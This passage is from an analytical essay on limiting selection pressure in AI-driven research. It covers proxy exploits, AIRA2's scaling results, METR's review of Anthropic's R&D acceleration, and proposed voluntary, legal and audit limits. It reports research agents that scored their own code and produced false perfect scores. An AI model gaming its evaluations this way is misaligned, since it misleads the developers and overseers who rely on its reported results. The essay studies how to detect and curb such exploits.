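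These gains don't contradict the finding about artifacts, because nobody just tested the top scorers. For the antibiotic-resistance enzyme, the chemists kept only negatively charged molecules, which earlier work had shown to be almost the only kind that inhibits it. They filtered the remaining molecules and inspected them by eye. Mailhot and colleagues also advise against looking only at the extreme top. In their experience, success rates are highest at around the top one molecule in 100,000, and artifacts start to appear within the top one in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion, the top one in a million is 13,200 molecules, so a chemist who tested only the first few hundred would pick all of them from the range where artifacts appear.

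Their search method also gave a little evidence for stopping early. It docks a random sample, looks for molecules similar to the best ones, docks those and repeats. Stopping it before it had found all the high-scoring molecules left the overall success rate about the same and raised the rate for the strongest inhibitors. The researchers suggest that the search finds large families of similar molecules first and that these are more promising. All 100 simulated searches drew on the same 241 laboratory results from one protein, so the finding needs testing on other proteins.

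### Choosing between a repair and a limit

The one-in-1,000 example helps show which remedy works better. The table gives the winner's expected true value for pools of 90 (the best limit for the original measure) and 1,000.

| Measure | Best of 90 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| All ordinary noise removed | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Nine exploits in ten removed | 1.72 | 1.98 |

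A developer comparing 1,000 candidates can go from 0.21 to 1.51 by comparing fewer, without changing the measure. Repairing the measure without limiting the search does better only if the repair removes about three quarters of the exploits; removing half would give 1.00. Making ordinary scores more accurate helps little when a pipeline compares too many candidates, but it is the most valuable improvement once a sensible limit is in place.

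A good repair to the measure is therefore better than a limit on the search, but a mediocre repair is worse. AIRA2's protocol was a good repair because it dealt with a whole class of errors at once. The agents no longer wrote the scoring code, so no bug in their code could produce a false perfect score. Correcting docking artifacts one at a time is a weaker repair because the next protein may produce a different artifact.

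Sometimes a developer cannot fix the proxy. The exploit may be too rare to have appeared in any test, or the true value may take years to emerge. Results from Aouad and colleagues also suggest that a proxy trained on known outcomes can improve only slowly when those outcomes are scarce. In these cases the developer can still compare fewer candidates, draw at random from the high scorers or avoid the extreme top of the list.

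After a repair, the developer should loosen the limit but not remove it. If the repair removes nine in ten exploits, the best pool size is about 650, as calculated earlier. A developer who decided that the measure was now safe and compared 10,000 candidates would lower the winner's value from 2.0 to 0.37.

AIRA2 itself combines the two remedies, although its developers describe only one of them as a safeguard. It picks programs to revise according to their rank, with a chance proportional to

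$$(N - r + 1)^5,$$

where N is the number of programs so far and r is the program's rank, with 1 the best. Among 100 programs, the top scorer has about a 6% chance of being picked, however far ahead its score is. A program with a false perfect score would therefore be the starting point for only a small share of new work, at least until its descendants inherited the flaw. The researchers didn't test the system with other selection strengths, so nobody knows how much this helped.

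The audit of AIRA2's code suggests another way to combine them. People could tell the six clean records from the other five by reading the code, but not from the scores alone. Nobody can read every program in a large search, but people can check the few that score best on the proxy, then correct the measure for any exploit they find before the next search begins.

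## What does a limit cost in a competitive field?

A developer loses no research value by limiting selection if the limit stops the search where true value peaks, because searching harder would produce worse work. Under a stricter limit, the developer gives up real gains that a competitor could make. Developers can have good reasons to accept a stricter limit, but they will find it hard to keep unless their competitors accept one too.

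### Limits at the peak and below it

In the one-in-1,000 example, a developer who knew that the winner's true value peaks at about 90 candidates would stop there even without a rule. A rival who compared 1,000 would get a much worse winner on average.

A developer who doesn't know where the peak is may stop well short of it. After a pilot of 2,000 candidates with no exploits, the cautious choice was about 65 candidates, because the exploit rate could still be as high as 0.15%. If the real rate were one in 10,000, the best of 65 would be worth 1.64 standard deviations and the best of 650 would be worth 2.0. The developer would lose 0.36 standard deviations by being cautious, and could recover some of that by running a larger pilot.

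Safety is another reason to stop early. Suppose an exploit does ten standard deviations of harm, but the developer bears only one of them and people who build on the false result bear the other nine. The developer still does best with 90 candidates, while the best number for everyone together is 27. Going from 90 to 27 spares other people 0.54 standard deviations of harm but leaves the developer 0.16 standard deviations worse off, so the developer has no self-interested reason to do it.

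### What less compute cost AIRA2

Results from AIRA2, Meta's research agent, give a rough idea of how much such a sacrifice lowers performance on real tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it with eight, four and one agents, each with its own GPU (a chip used to train models). In another version, eight agents started every attempt from scratch instead of building on earlier programs. The table gives each version's average percentile rank among human entrants.

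| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so halving the number of GPUs did not measurably lower performance after a day. Going down to one GPU lowered it by 15.0 points. Using independent attempts instead of evolution lowered it by 7.8 points at 24 hours and 10.8 at 72 hours. At 72 hours, eight GPUs running independent attempts did hardly better than one GPU with evolution.

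The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs with one, two, four and eight agents. For N agents after t hours, the predicted rank is

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t + 1)\,\log(\beta N + 1),$$

with α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithms, but base 10 roughly reproduces its results. For eight agents after 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, so g is 2.81 and P is 73.8, two points above the measured rank.

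The law predicts 69.7 for four agents, which means halving the agents would lose about four points, instead of the 0.6 in the table. The measurements are too noisy to settle which is right. The law also predicts that four agents would need about 61 hours to match what eight do in 24. If a developer halved the total compute and split the rest optimally between agents and hours, the loss would be about 3.5 points. Cutting total compute by 90% would lose about 15 points.

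The formula can estimate how much a developer loses by setting a limit, but it can't help them choose where to set it. The researchers chose a curve that always rises towards 100, so it could never show a peak.

Keeping an old limit sacrifices more performance when the measure improves. Stopping at 24 hours instead of 72 lost 4.2 points with AIRA2's hidden evaluation, but nothing when agents reported their own scores.

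A better model can matter more than any of this. With Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 reached a rank of 71.7 in three hours, about the same as it reached in 24 hours with Gemini 3.0. A developer with a slightly better model could therefore search for an eighth of the time and still keep up, but developers with the same model would not have this advantage.

All these figures are for limits on compute, which limit selection only indirectly. A developer could weaken selection without using less compute by testing fewer candidates more thoroughly. The number of candidates that a given amount of compute can test also varies widely. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that older agents using one GPU could evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heaviest tasks, while the same GPU could grade thousands of short proposals. The version with independent attempts comes closer to a limit on selection, because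 no program descends from an earlier winner. But it also stops agents from learning from each other's work, so the loss of 7.8 points is not purely due to weaker selection.

The table may also overstate how much a limit would hold back real research. Winning solutions to many of these competitions are public, and the researchers warn that a longer search may simply give the model more chances to recall one.

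### Where a limit is expensive

A limit does the most harm where a check can reliably recognize good work. Iyengar's formula shows how large the difference can be in the earlier case, where one idea in 100 is good and the check passes every good idea.

| Check | Chance of returning a good idea, 50 candidates | Chance, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passes no bad ideas | 39% | 99% |
| Passes 5% of bad ideas | 16% | 17% |

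With the perfect check, a developer limited to 50 candidates falls 60 percentage points behind a rival who compares 500. The gap is only one point with the imperfect check, even though the rival still compares ten times as many candidates.

Formal mathematics is close to the first row if the goal is to solve problems, because a computer can check the proof. Making a program run faster is also close to it, provided the timing test is sound. A limit is still a considerable disadvantage in fields where an inexpensive experiment gives a fairly clear answer. The disadvantage is small where the outcome depends on judgement, such as whether a question was worth asking or whether a theory explains anything.

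Limits therefore put a competitor at the greatest disadvantage in the fields that need them least. AI research is hard to classify because it belongs partly with these fields and partly with those that need limits more. A developer can quickly measure whether a change helps a small model on a benchmark, but often has to rely on judgement about whether it will help a much larger model with real work until someone pays to test it.

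### The pressure from rivals

Many pipelines have never needed a deliberate limit because their budgets imposed one, but budgets limit selection less as evaluation gets cheaper. Some of the remaining human work may also disappear. People had to prepare the data splits for AIRA2, but its developers expect future agents to do this themselves. If scoring a candidate becomes ten times cheaper, a rival can compare 10,000 candidates for the price of 1,000. Without exploits, this raises the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.72, so a developer who stays at 1,000 falls behind by 0.43 standard deviations on every project.

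AI is also speeding up AI research. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

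The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, has been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index is also a proxy, and it is most informative about tasks with clear answers.

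When progress is faster, a delay of any given length leaves a developer further behind. Suppose a limit slows a developer's research by 10%. After a year, the developer is 1.2 months behind an otherwise equal rival. If both are moving at twice the old pace, that gap represents as much progress as 2.4 months used to.

How much a limit slows research depends on how much labour and computing power it wastes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double overall progress. Part of her reasoning is a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. In that model, a limit that wasted a fifth of the labour would slow software progress by about 11%. If it also wasted a fifth of the computing power, the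 slowdown would be 20%.

It is harder to tell whether a small delay would stay small. If better AI keeps making research faster, the leading developer gets the better research tools first and the gap widens. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is less confident. He thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but they don't rule out a shortage of computing power that caps progress at several times today's pace.

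Rivals and investors also see proxy scores long before anyone knows the true value. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people optimize for the wrong thing because productivity gains are obvious at once, while real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. In the running example, a rival with 1,000 candidates would report a higher score than a developer with 90 about 92% of the time, even though the rival's winner would be an exploit in 63% of cases. Funders, customers and job applicants who saw only the scores would prefer the rival. Even a developer that sets its limit at the peak can therefore lose money and staff while producing better research.

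### Will poor signals slow everyone down?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks the race will be less decisive than this suggests, because automated research will be "bottlenecked on signal". He argues that AI models get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks companies have only descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the work. Learning more from each example doesn't help a model if there are no relevant examples.

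Reed doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap. Automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model was really better at a skill without access to the real task. Some of the information they would need doesn't exist yet, because people reveal what they want only when they respond to a real product. A company that improved its AI against its own benchmarks would therefore seem to be approaching superintelligence, but its gains wouldn't carry over to the outside world.

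He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work itself. Even there, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes.

If Reed is right, then outside coding a developer gains little by searching harder for high internal scores, so limiting that search would sacrifice little. The advantage would go to whichever developer learned most from real use.

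Other writers have reached similar conclusions. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that people now use AI in settings too complex for the available signal to improve it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability against internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark figures from a different index, which may account for some of the gap. The internal tasks were also messier, but that is the difference Reed is worried about.

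The most serious problem for Reed's argument is that the leading companies are automating coding and AI experiments. The acceleration METR found was on well-specified tasks, where Reed would expect it. A developer that applied less selection pressure on these tasks could fall behind even if Reed is right about everything else.

Another reply is that an AI might learn quickly enough on the job to make up for missing practice. Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning method was best without testing it on varied real problems. This is a good answer for an isolated data centre, but companies with many customers already get such problems from them.

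A poor signal also doesn't have to stop progress. If its errors are ordinary noise, harder selection still improves the winner, only more slowly. Reed's argument holds only if the errors get worse under selection, and the SWE-bench figure doesn't show that by itself. The figure is still a good reason for developers to invest in better measurement, whatever they decide about limits.

### Voluntary limits and shared standards

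A voluntary limit set at the peak can last because it benefits the developer, at least if buyers and funders eventually learn which results were real. Whether a lower limit lasts depends on the developer's goodwill and on who decides whether the company has reached it.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how much room for judgment that decision can leave. Cotra summarizes the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up can be observed or expected, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said in the public version of a report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure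 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expects. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so someone had to judge whether the threshold had been crossed. A limit on the number of candidates is easier to apply because it is a count, as long as everyone agrees on what to count.

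If all the main developers followed the same limit, none would fall behind the others because of it, but they would still give up some research. A shared limit would be easiest to run where developers already use the same evaluator. For example, the operator of a benchmark can cap private testing and publish every score, as Singh and colleagues recommended for Chatbot Arena. Each developer would still gain by secretly exceeding the limit in its internal work.

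Developers may want a common limit in principle but resist a strict one. Brinsa reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. A month later, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been circulating. He judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make dangerous models harder to block. This is one critic's reading, but it is a reason not to leave companies to design a shared limit that would bind them.

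### Legal limits on pace

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than voluntary promises, though none was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

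None of these proposals is designed to limit how hard a company selects among research ideas. Approval before release could catch an exploit in a finished model but wouldn't affect the research that led to it. The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth comes closest, but a company could comply by running fewer projects and selecting just as hard within each one.

A limit on growth also needs a measure of capabilities, and it would reverse the usual incentive, because a company near the limit would benefit from a low score. METR's analyses put Anthropic's pace at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, so with a legal ceiling of twice the old pace, the company could have been well under or well over the limit, depending on which analysis the regulator accepted. This problem may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that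 the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities, but AIRA2 did about as well with half the GPUs, so a moderate cap might change very little. Narayanan suggests instead regulating closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with no people involved. He considers this a more important and practical target than compute thresholds. Requiring people to take part at certain points would fit well with having them examine the highest-scoring candidates. But a regulator would have to see inside the company to know whether they were examining the work or just approving it. US law also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

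### Could outsiders check?

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate a company's research in some depth, but that publishing what they find is hard. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Investigating this one company took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

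Companies would raise the same objection to sharing the records needed to check a limit on selection, because a complete log lists every candidate that failed and would save a rival from trying the same things. Inspectors could probably announce whether a company had kept to its limit, but the public would have to trust them.

Private inspection can still produce findings that the developer dislikes. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with too few respondents. More inspectors may soon have access. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

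A cap on submissions would be the easiest limit for auditors to verify if an outside organization runs the evaluator. To check a cap on all candidates, auditors would also need the company's logs and computing records. A limit on the pace of research would be the hardest to check, since even with eleven weeks of access, METR could only narrow its estimate to a range of 1.3 to 3.
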